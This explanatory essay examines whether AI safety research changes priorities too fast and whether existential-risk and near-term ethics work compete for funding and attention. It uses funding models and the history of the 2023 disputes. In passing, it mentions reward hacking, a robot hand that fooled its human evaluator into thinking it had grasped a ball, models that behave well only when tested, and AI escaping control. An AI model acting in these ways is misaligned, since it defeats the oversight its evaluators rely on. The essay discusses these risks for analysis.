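# Do AI safety priorities change too fast, and do existential-risk and near-term work crowd each other out?

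## The two complaints and the terms they use

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from biased hiring software to the possibility that machines more capable than people escape human control. Money, researchers and public attention for this work are limited, and two complaints about how people allocate them are common. Some critics say that priorities change so often that researchers drop programmes before they can produce results. Others say that work on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, takes resources from work on near-term harms, which AI is causing now or will soon cause, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and job loss. Conversely, some people who worry about extinction think that present-day problems get effort that should go to a far larger danger.

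The complaint that priorities change too fast is about turnover, the rate at which a field replaces its main research directions. A research direction is a line of work with its own question and methods. Critics fear that high turnover destroys research continuity, which means keeping people, funding and questions in place long enough for a programme to reach results. The complaint that existential-risk and near-term work compete is about crowding out, where growth in one kind of work leaves the other with fewer resources than it would otherwise have had. Two kinds of work can also be complements, so that more attention or money for one brings more for the other.

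Either complaint could be true while the other is false. If a field of 500 researchers on a fixed budget dropped its main question every January and took up a new one, it would finish very little, but the changes would take no funding from people studying discrimination. If a field kept to one question for twenty years and grew so fast that foundations, newspapers and doctoral students lost interest in everything else about AI, it would crowd out other work severely without ever changing its priorities.

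People treat the two complaints as one partly because short AI timelines can contribute to both. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel that there is no time to stand around writing papers. The same person has an obvious reason to prioritise preventing extinction over fixing biased hiring software. But the complaints need separate evidence, because showing that researchers move from topic to topic doesn't show that they took grants from anyone else.

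### Two research traditions

AI safety began as a philosophical worry. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom argued that the outcome could be so good or so bad that we must work on aligning a superintelligence with human interests before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would kill everyone. The community that formed around these ideas overlapped with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their resources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research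 papers and prize competitions.

The turn to machine learning has a convenient marker. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They listed five research problems:

- avoiding damaging side effects;
- avoiding reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted;
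- supervising a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often;
- exploring safely during learning;
- coping with conditions that differ from those in training.

A researcher could work on any of these without holding a view about superintelligence, and that made the field much easier to join.

AI ethics grew out of the study of systems already in use. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace it to older research on the social effects of algorithms and say that it gained momentum once deployed systems began causing visible, documented harms. Its researchers focused on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and gave particular weight to the experience of the people affected. Since 2018, the field has had two main conferences of its own: the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability,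 and Transparency.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together, and they tend to diagnose the same failure differently. For example, a model that ranks job applicants might mark women down. Someone trained in AI safety is likely to ask how the objective given to the model differed from what its designers intended. Someone trained in AI ethics is likely to ask whose past decisions supplied the data, who chose to automate the ranking, and how a rejected applicant can contest it.

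In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad and a narrow definition of the field. Under the broad definition, which they favour, a project is AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the narrow one, the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harms from future systems. The competition complaint requires two distinct fields, but the broad definition includes most research on algorithmic bias, so a grant that moves from bias to extinction risk stays within AI safety. One workable division defines AI safety as research on aligning, understanding and securing highly capable AI, and AI ethics as research on harms AI causes to people and groups, including fairness, privacy and accountability.

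Even so, the field of AI safety covers more than one type of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out an international list of safety priorities that includes loss of control over AI, but also near-term harms such as sexual abuse imagery and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. Counting all "safety" papers as existential-risk papers will therefore overstate how much work is done on existential risk.

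### How the quarrel became public

Bad feeling between the camps predates their public fight. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) reports that one side called long-term concerns overblown and a distraction, while some on the other side replied that long-term problems dwarfed any near-term concern. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) describes a "fuzzy split" in AI policy along the same line.

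Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that people who say "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term by capability and long-term by impact. Short AI timelines make the labels more confusing, because a person who expects superintelligence in two years regards extinction as a near-term risk. The contrast between existential risk and near-term harms therefore rests mostly on severity, permanence and certainty, and little on timing.

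The public quarrel began in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, let them automate away all the jobs, or risk losing control of civilisation. It cited both Bostrom's book on superintelligence and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 AI ethics paper on the harms of large language models.

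Four researchers behind the Stochastic Parrots paper, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the letter's citation of it. Their reply of 31 March, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), is among the clearest statements of the distraction argument, which holds that discussing existential risk draws resources away from near-term harms. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They accused the letter's backers of addressing none of the ongoing harms, and named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. That accusation goes a little too far, since the letter discusses propaganda and jobs and calls for liability for AI-caused harm, but its central demand did concern systems that nobody had yet built. Mitchell also told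 Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that called reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence leaves out present harms, but the Center said in the press release that addressing them was also crucial. By August, an editorial in the journal *Nature* had dismissed talk of existential risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks, but grants that "there are issues of resource allocation, of course". The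 disagreement about crowding out is over how large those issues are.

### Five research directions

Arguments about turnover usually turn on the fate of particular research directions, and five of them come up repeatedly.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and choose. Its proponents wanted to understand this before anyone built such an agent. The research draws on decision theory and logic and doesn't require experiments on any particular AI system.

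Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to adjust the model towards outputs they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated system a new behaviour.

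RLHF depends on human evaluators being able to judge an AI system's behavior accurately. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a case in which a robot hand sat in front of a ball and the evaluator rated it highly, believing it had grasped the ball. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. In one proposal, debate, an AI system defends its answer against another system's challenges, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone decides which system won.

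Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it will produce something dangerous, such as instructions for making a toxic chemical. They mostly measure behaviour from the outside. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's outputs by studying the computations inside it. It is appealing partly because a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tests it.

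### Share and amount

Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on AI risk in one year, 40 of them on fairness, and five years later they publish 400, 100 of them on fairness. The share of fairness research (its percentage of the total) has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the amount (its absolute size) has grown to two and a half times its earlier level. A critic who cites the share and a defender who cites the amount will both be right.

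Whether the share or the amount matters depends on the resource. Space on a newspaper's front page and time in a minister's diary are nearly fixed, so a smaller share usually means a smaller amount. Grant money and researchers can come in from outside, so in a growing field one side's share may fall without leaving it with less. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, define the divide between safety and ethics as a struggle over "scarce resources", listing attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. This definition assumes scarcity, which needs to be checked for each resource.

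The same arithmetic can make turnover look higher than it is. The Singapore list had three main areas in 2025, and in 2026 its organisers added a fourth, the resilience of society when AI systems fail or people misuse them. Each of the older areas now takes up a smaller fraction of the list, though the organisers dropped none of them. Percentages alone don't show whether a field has dropped old work or only added new work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field published in July 2026, therefore prints the total number of recorded events above each column of percentages.

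### Trend and counterfactual

Crowding out is a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. If A is the money that near-term work received, and C is the money it would have received had existential-risk work not grown, then crowding out is C − A, whenever that is above zero. A chart of past funding shows A, but nobody observes C. Some invented figures, in millions of dollars a year for near-term work, show how much the trend and the counterfactual can differ.

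| Before | After (A) | After, had existential-risk work not grown (C) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 | Growth, with 5 crowded out |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Decline, with no crowding out |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | Growth, 3 of it thanks to existential-risk work: complements |

The decline in the middle row might be due to a donor's bankruptcy. The growth in the top row would seem to refute the distraction argument to anyone who saw only the first two columns.

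The complaint about turnover also relies on a counterfactual, though people notice it less. The record shows that researchers left a direction, but whether they left too early depends on what results they would have reached by staying, and some abandoned programmes would surely have produced nothing useful.

### Which evidence bears on which complaint

Randomised survey experiments are the closest researchers come to observing C. A researcher shows some people a text about extinction risk, shows others something else, and compares how much each group then cares about near-term harms. The comparison group stands in for the world without the extinction message. The result depends on the question asked, because people may say they are as worried about discrimination as ever and still rank it lower against other issues. That ranking is salience, and politicians may respond to it more than to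 worry. These experiments test competition for public concern, but they provide no evidence about turnover and little about where foundations send their money.

Counts of published papers and records of grants bear on both complaints. Sorting them into safety and ethics gives each field's total and share, and sorting them by research direction and year gives turnover. Neither provides a comparison group, so the best chance of estimating what would have happened otherwise is a sudden shock that affects one kind of work but not the other, such as a large donor's arrival or collapse. Keyword searches can also overstate turnover, because they count a direction as abandoned when researchers have renamed it or its methods have become ordinary engineering practice.

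News coverage and government action are relevant almost entirely to the question of competition. We want to know whether journalists who wrote more about extinction wrote less about discrimination than they otherwise would have, and whether lawmakers who took up catastrophic risk dropped provisions on present harms or passed both. The letters of 2023 have exact dates, so one can compare the months before and after them. But a good deal else changed in those months, so any difference may not be due to the letters.

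The most useful evidence on turnover is the history of particular programmes and organisations. A count can show that a research direction shrank, but only a record of who left, which funders withdrew and what reasons they gave can help distinguish a programme that had failed from one that ended before it had enough time to succeed.

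## The argument that one set of AI risks takes resources from the other

The fullest popular statement of the distraction argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Noema magazine published it in July 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Richards and colleagues argued that making extinction a global priority would divert attention and resources from AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity. Governments pass only so many laws each year, they wrote, academics have limited time, and money goes to whatever society treats as a priority. They doubted that all of AI's risks could be priorities at once, because people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention gathers on a few subjects at a time. They did not want research on extinction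 to stop, but they objected to ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Joy Buolamwini (2023), a computer scientist known for measuring bias in commercial face-analysis systems, argued that some people minimise existing AI harms by calling hypothetical ones more important. Doing so "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", she wrote in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, a book extract published by MIT Technology Review. Her criticism is of people who rank the two, so it does not apply to someone who worries about both without ranking them.

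Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They distinguished urgency from importance, and guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, harms that we can reduce now should come first, and institutions that learn to handle those will be better placed to handle later ones. This reasoning depends on the forecast that runaway AI is not close, so anyone with short AI timelines will reject it.

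### Premises and a conclusion

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected versions of the argument from the press and blogs and reconstructed them as follows.

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation;
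   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim legislation at possible future AI.
2. If discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it is happening, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

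Investment in generative AI did rise sharply, to $25.2 billion by the figure they cite, nearly eight times the 2022 level. But they argue that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry, which is a simpler explanation than the worry causing the investment. This seems right, and it makes 2023 a hard year to study, because a single product launch changed much of what researchers might want to measure.

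On the influence of executives, they point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement, and that executives had power over policy long before anyone discussed rogue AI. They accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but attribute that lobbying to ordinary commercial motives.

Their argument about corporate framing is weaker. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model unacceptable, and that Google withdrew the feature. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, and infer that OpenAI wanted less discussion of all harms. But a company can silence its employees about specific problems and still talk freely in public about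 distant ones. Neither example is much evidence of which risks companies prefer to discuss.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples refute the claim that politicians attend only to future risks. They can't show whether politicians would have done more about present harms if nobody had raised extinction, which is what the crowding-out argument claims.

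Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, arguing that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They concede that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean the training data, while one worried about extinction might regard that as useless. Overall, they conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

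There are two reasons to give this verdict less weight. Much of the empirical evidence against the second premise and the conclusion comes from a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who examined indicators such as search trends and funding, so citing Grunewald and Swoboda and colleagues as two findings against distraction counts much of the same evidence twice. In addition, Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause. He is therefore hardly neutral, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

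The reconstruction also leaves out the premise that Richards and colleagues cared about most. Their argument requires only that money and attention are limited, that more of them is going to existential risk, and that the increase comes out of near-term work rather than something else. It doesn't depend on hype or on executives acting in bad faith, so someone could accept it while rejecting all four of the effects listed by Swoboda and colleagues.

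### What companies might gain

Some critics think AI companies want the distraction. In 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that corporate labs use pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. An opinion piece in The Wire Science suggests that companies do this because warning about a hypothetical threat costs them far less than fixing the harm they are already doing. Lazar and colleagues were more worried about market power, because they thought the regulations proposed by industry leaders who signed the extinction statement would further entrench those leaders. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add the risk of "safety-washing": if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, a developer can keep talking about safety while resisting effective regulation.

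This version of the argument could be true even if crowding out doesn't happen. A company might improve its reputation by warning about extinction while fairness researchers keep all their grants. Crowding out could also happen without any company's involvement, if sincere philanthropists moved their money from fairness research to work on extinction risk.

The evidence about motives is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens the public about AI may bring more regulation on itself now. The industry is also divided. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that current problems deserved our full attention, and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere criticised the focus on existential risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema article, is a Google vice president. Talk of extinction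 could still benefit particular companies, especially a market leader that can afford to comply with expensive rules. A company using extinction as cover should support rules for hypothetical future models and oppose rules that bind the products it sells today, so its lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its public statements. Buolamwini proposed a blunter test of sincerity, which is whether companies that fear their tools could end humanity decline to release them.

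### The mirror argument

People who fear extinction can make the same complaint in reverse. As Kasirzadeh recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, which he said were not "existentially serious". Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern issues, which obviously would not kill everyone, derailed the effort to prevent extinction. Their argument also has a simple structure:

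1. Resources for reducing AI risk are limited.
2. Extinction would end every other concern, along with everyone who holds it.
3. Near-term work absorbs resources that would otherwise reduce the risk of extinction.
4. Therefore, near-term work has a hidden cost that may be far larger than its benefits.

The online essay *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists several replies to the claim in its title. The replies are that mass death would affect everyone, while current harms affect fewer people; that extinction-level threats take more effort to prepare for; that laws already cover current harms, but few rules deal with extinction; and that if AI improves very fast, there will be little time to react.

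The point about laws is the most useful because it concerns where extra effort would do the most good, but it is easy to overstate. A law against discrimination does nothing for a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, and somebody has to pay for the investigation that would tell her. Roytburg and Miller describe a related "scoping argument" from the safety side, which questions whether AI ethics recommendations are tractable.

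Some defenders of existential-risk work also think that near-term campaigns lose them political goodwill. In their view, officials who dislike AI ethics have come to distrust the word "safety" altogether and stop listening before anyone mentions extinction. If so, near-term work would crowd out existential-risk work even without taking any of its funding.

The reverse argument has the same gap as the original. Its second premise is true by definition, but its third is an empirical claim that the size of the stakes can't establish. Even if people who read about extinction remain just as worried about bias, people who read about bias could become less worried about extinction.

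### How likely, and harm to whom

Much of the dispute over resources is about how likely existential risks are. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the reasoning of speakers in debates about AI risk, groups the claim that existential risk "crowds out" concrete harms with claims that doom scenarios are contrived, that nobody can validly assign them a probability, and that superintelligence is far off. A person who thinks the danger is imaginary will see any spending on it as a diversion, whatever budget it comes from.

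Richards and colleagues compare prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even a very unlikely extinction would take priority over every other problem. They say people don't reason this way in practice. We spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a large strike is improbable, even though it could wipe us out.

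However, one can worry about extinction without using infinities. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing them all amounts to eight million expected deaths. To compare two grants, one also has to know how much each would change the outcome. A $10 million programme would save 8,000 lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, but only eight if it lowered the chance by one in a billion. Correcting a hospital tool whose errors kill 100 patients a year would save fewer lives than the optimistic estimate and more than the pessimistic one, and nobody can measure which estimate is closer to the truth.

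*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that we should give priority to governing demonstrable harms because the warning signs of superintelligent catastrophe, such as AI improving itself, had failed to appear after sixty years. That was easier to argue in 2025 than in late 2026, when AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. The absence of a warning sign is also weak evidence if the sign would appear only shortly before the danger.

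Doubts about extinction risk from AI don't automatically help near-term AI work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if AI catastrophe is less likely than people thought, poverty, global health and climate change also become more attractive causes. A donor who stopped believing that AI could cause extinction might give everything to malaria prevention, which wouldn't help researchers studying biased software.

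The other dispute is over whose harm counts. Buolamwini calls people "excoded" when AI systems harm them or shut them out, such as a patient left without care by a hospital's triage software, a borrower refused a loan, or a tenant rejected by a screening algorithm. Anyone can be excoded, she writes, but people who are already marginalised are at greater risk. She borrows the idea of structural violence from the sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for institutions that harm people by keeping them from meeting their basic needs. On this view, it is a mistake to rank harms by how suddenly they kill. Critics of existential-risk work say this ranking leads to what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice", because it postpones fairness until someone has neutralised a speculative threat.

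Defenders of existential-risk work can point out that extinction would kill marginalised people too, but this does not answer the objection about distribution. If one group is harmed today while another decides to spend the money elsewhere, the first group has a complaint even if the decision maximises expected lives saved.

Longtermists, who think that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, also count people who do not yet exist. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, cutting its chance by one in a billion is worth another 1,000 lives, and reducing extinction risk now does more good than the hospital programme even under the pessimistic estimate. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the grant because only one of them counts future lives.

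### Three models of the budget

None of this shows whether one kind of work takes resources from the other. Suppose near-term work receives $60 million a year and existential-risk work receives $40 million, and then alarm about extinction brings existential-risk work another $30 million. The effect on near-term work depends on where that money comes from.

Suppose near-term work receives $60 million of a $100 million budget, and funding for existential-risk work then rises by $30 million. If the total budget is fixed, near-term work loses $30 million. If the increase comes from a donor who had never funded work on AI, the total grows and near-term work keeps its $60 million. If the two kinds of work are complements, funding for existential-risk work also raises funding for near-term work, perhaps because a foundation worried about extinction also pays for audits of existing systems. At 20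 cents for each extra dollar of existential-risk funding, near-term work would gain $6 million.

A single number, *k*, captures the difference:

change in near-term funding = *k* × change in existential-risk funding

In this example, it is −1 for the fixed budget, 0 for the growing one and +0.2 for the complements. The last column below adds a test in which existential-risk work later loses $20 million because a donor goes bankrupt.

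| Model | *k* | Near-term funding at the start ($m) | After existential-risk work gains 30 | Near-term share at that point | After existential-risk work then loses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | −1 | 60 | 30 | 30% | 50 |
| Growing budget | 0 | 60 | 60 | 46% | 60 |
| Complements | +0.2 | 60 | 66 | 49% | 62 |

The near-term share starts at 60% and falls in every row, so it can't tell the three models apart.

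The predicted amounts do differ, but the example assumes that nothing else changed. Suppose the release of ChatGPT alone would have added $40 million to near-term work. The three models then predict $70 million, $100 million and $106 million after the alarm, so near-term funding rises in all of them. The budget is still "fixed" in the sense that existential-risk work can't enlarge it. Growth in near-term funding therefore doesn't distinguish the models either.

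The last column is more informative. When existential-risk funding suddenly falls for reasons unrelated to near-term work, near-term funding should recover if the budget is fixed, stay the same if the existential-risk money was new, and fall if the two are complements. Following individual funders also helps. If one kind of work crowds out the other, the same foundation should cut one grant and make another, whereas a growing budget requires donors who are new to the subject. If the two are complements, existential-risk funders should pay for near-term work, or near-term groups should win support because of alarm they did not create.

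*k* probably varies by resource, and public concern may not be limited in the way money and legislative time are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It takes survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in Zurich as evidence against the claim that one set of risks distracts individuals from the other, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

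### Where one kind of work helps the other

Defenders of existential-risk work often reply that the two kinds of work complement each other. They argue that learning one reason to fear a technology seldom makes people relax about its other dangers. Parents who hear that a company's baby formula is contaminated don't trust its cereal more. They accept that limited funding forces choices, and that some remedies for today's systems won't work on more capable ones. But they think most measures against one kind of harm either help with the other or have no effect on it.

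An opinion piece in TIME argues that independent auditors have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could also catch future systems evading human control. It makes a similar case for requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the fast.ai article, later said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He considered individuals' opinions separately from competition between advocacy coalitions, and thought the fear had not come true in either case. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is notable because he had argued the other side, but it is one informed person's reading of events.

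The reply depends on worry turning into resources. A more worried public may give a regulator a bigger budget, but it can't add weeks to the legislative year. Some conflicts are also about what the rules should be, and a bigger budget would not resolve them. Richards and colleagues give the example of limiting the open release of AI models, which might help prevent an uncontrollable system from spreading but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

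Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair our ability to deal with known harms, but "The converse is not true." Scarcity alone can't justify this claim, since money or time moved in either direction is lost to the side it left. The claim makes sense only if near-term work also reduces existential risk while existential-risk work does little for near-term harms. They believe something like this, because they expect that dealing with manipulation and military misuse today would help prevent an extinction event later.

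Some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence argue the opposite, that work on existential risk does more for near-term problems than near-term work does for existential risk. They say a halt would also slow job losses and the concentration of power, whereas a developer that fixes a biased model can carry on building more powerful ones. Whether a measure against one set of risks also reduces the other probably depends on the measure. Some may do little beyond their original purpose, such as safeguards against AI-enabled fraud or secret research on controlling a superintelligence.

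### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the assumption that the two kinds of risk are separate. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

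Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and mass surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and none of the earlier harms would have threatened humanity on its own.

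Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic's disruption. A collapse would have to be permanent to be existential, yet permanence is the least developed part of the case. Kasirzadeh also grants that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations and find early warning signs.

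If the hypothesis is right, some near-term spending also reduces existential risk. Suppose $25 million of the $60 million for near-term work goes to countering disinformation and protecting infrastructure. That money would reduce both kinds of risk, and moving it to research on superintelligence might leave the total risk higher. But Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm has existential implications, so a project on biased lending might still count as purely near-term. Kasirzadeh also proposes different institutions for the two hypotheses, with centralised international control for superintelligence and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors for accumulating harms. A government could fund both but would have to decide how much each gets.

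### Proposals for cooperation

Researchers were trying to bring the camps together well before 2023, and Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss two such attempts. Seth Baum wanted to reconcile "presentists", who focus on existing AI, with "futurists", who focus on radically transformative AI. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed bridging what they called "two seemingly separate communities". Proposals like these assume that the camps are more hostile to each other than their differences justify.

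Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the labels caused some of the conflict. They gave the example of Oren Etzioni, who cited a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not an existential threat because it was not coming soon. Other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument for worrying about superhuman AI never relied on its coming soon. The real disagreement was over how important and tractable the problem was to work on now. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to state which capabilities, impacts, and degrees of certainty and extremity they had in mind. Their proposal assumes that misunderstanding is a large part of the conflict, but researchers who understand each other may still compete for the same grants.

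Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in *Bridging the Gap*, emphasised joint action over mutual understanding. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons and leave the underlying dispute unresolved. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the dispute looks intractable. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. For AI, they suggested rules on military uses and measures against disinformation. People focused on near-term harms might support the disinformation measures to protect today's elections, while people focused on existential risk might support them to preserve society's ability to make sound decisions about far more powerful systems.

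Stix and Maas assume that a community has more influence on policy when it presents a united front. They contrast the public feuding over nanotechnology in the early 2000s with the scientists who jointly set standards for genetic engineering in 1975 and those whose agreement on missile defence helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting it. These three chosen cases illustrate the point without establishing it, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have" hurt nanotechnology policy. They acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose, which skips the underlying dispute, might break down as AI changes or cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It might also produce only principles so vague that everyone can sign them without having to follow them.

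Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and organise all of this work as one field. They compare three ways of structuring AI safety research. In the Safe Scenario, funders rank projects by how much harm of any kind they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows how to prevent it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but only projects that use engineering methods qualify. They think the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm, because each of the others automatically pushes aside useful projects and experts. The Catastrophic Scenario also favours researchers willing to present experiments on current models as preparation for future ones, even when their results are no better than anyone else's.

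Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophic risk would still get priority in the Safe Scenario if it had more merit, although they suspect that it does not. This assumes that funders can compare the merits of a project that might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, or one in a billion, with those of a project that fixes a hospital's software. The Safe Scenario could also intensify the competition that they want to end. Two fields with separate donors can grow without affecting each other, but if both apply to the same fund, every grant to one leaves less money for the other.

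## The argument that fast-changing priorities damage research

Critics worry that when AI safety changes direction, programmes go unfinished, know-how disappears as teams break up, and students who trained for the old direction find that it has lost its funding. They also fear that researchers who have watched this happen will choose only projects that produce results within months.

### What a field loses when it drops a programme

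If funders drop 20% of a field's programmes each year for reasons unrelated to merit, such as a donor's change of mind, a two-year programme has a 64% chance (0.8²) of reaching its end. A six-year programme has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶).

The cuts also increase the years of work needed per completed programme, proportionally more for long programmes than for short ones, because the total includes years spent on programmes that were later dropped. The table assumes that cuts come at the end of each year, including the last, and that a dropped programme is worth nothing.

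| Chance of a cut each year | Two-year programme: chance of finishing | Six-year programme: chance of finishing | Years of work per finished two-year programme | Years of work per finished six-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 14.1 |

With no cuts, a six-year programme is worth doing if its result is more than three times as valuable as that of a two-year one. With cuts of 20% a year, its result has to be five times as valuable. A researcher who understood this would sensibly choose short projects, even if she believed that the field's most important questions took six years to answer. She might make this choice only because she expects other people to be impatient or to follow fashion, even if she is patient and doesn't care about fashion herself.

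Teams have tacit knowledge that they use but have never written down, such as which training runs tend to fail and which exciting results turned out to be bugs. AI safety may be unusually bad at preserving this knowledge. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. When researchers share what they know only with colleagues, that knowledge can be lost when the colleagues leave.

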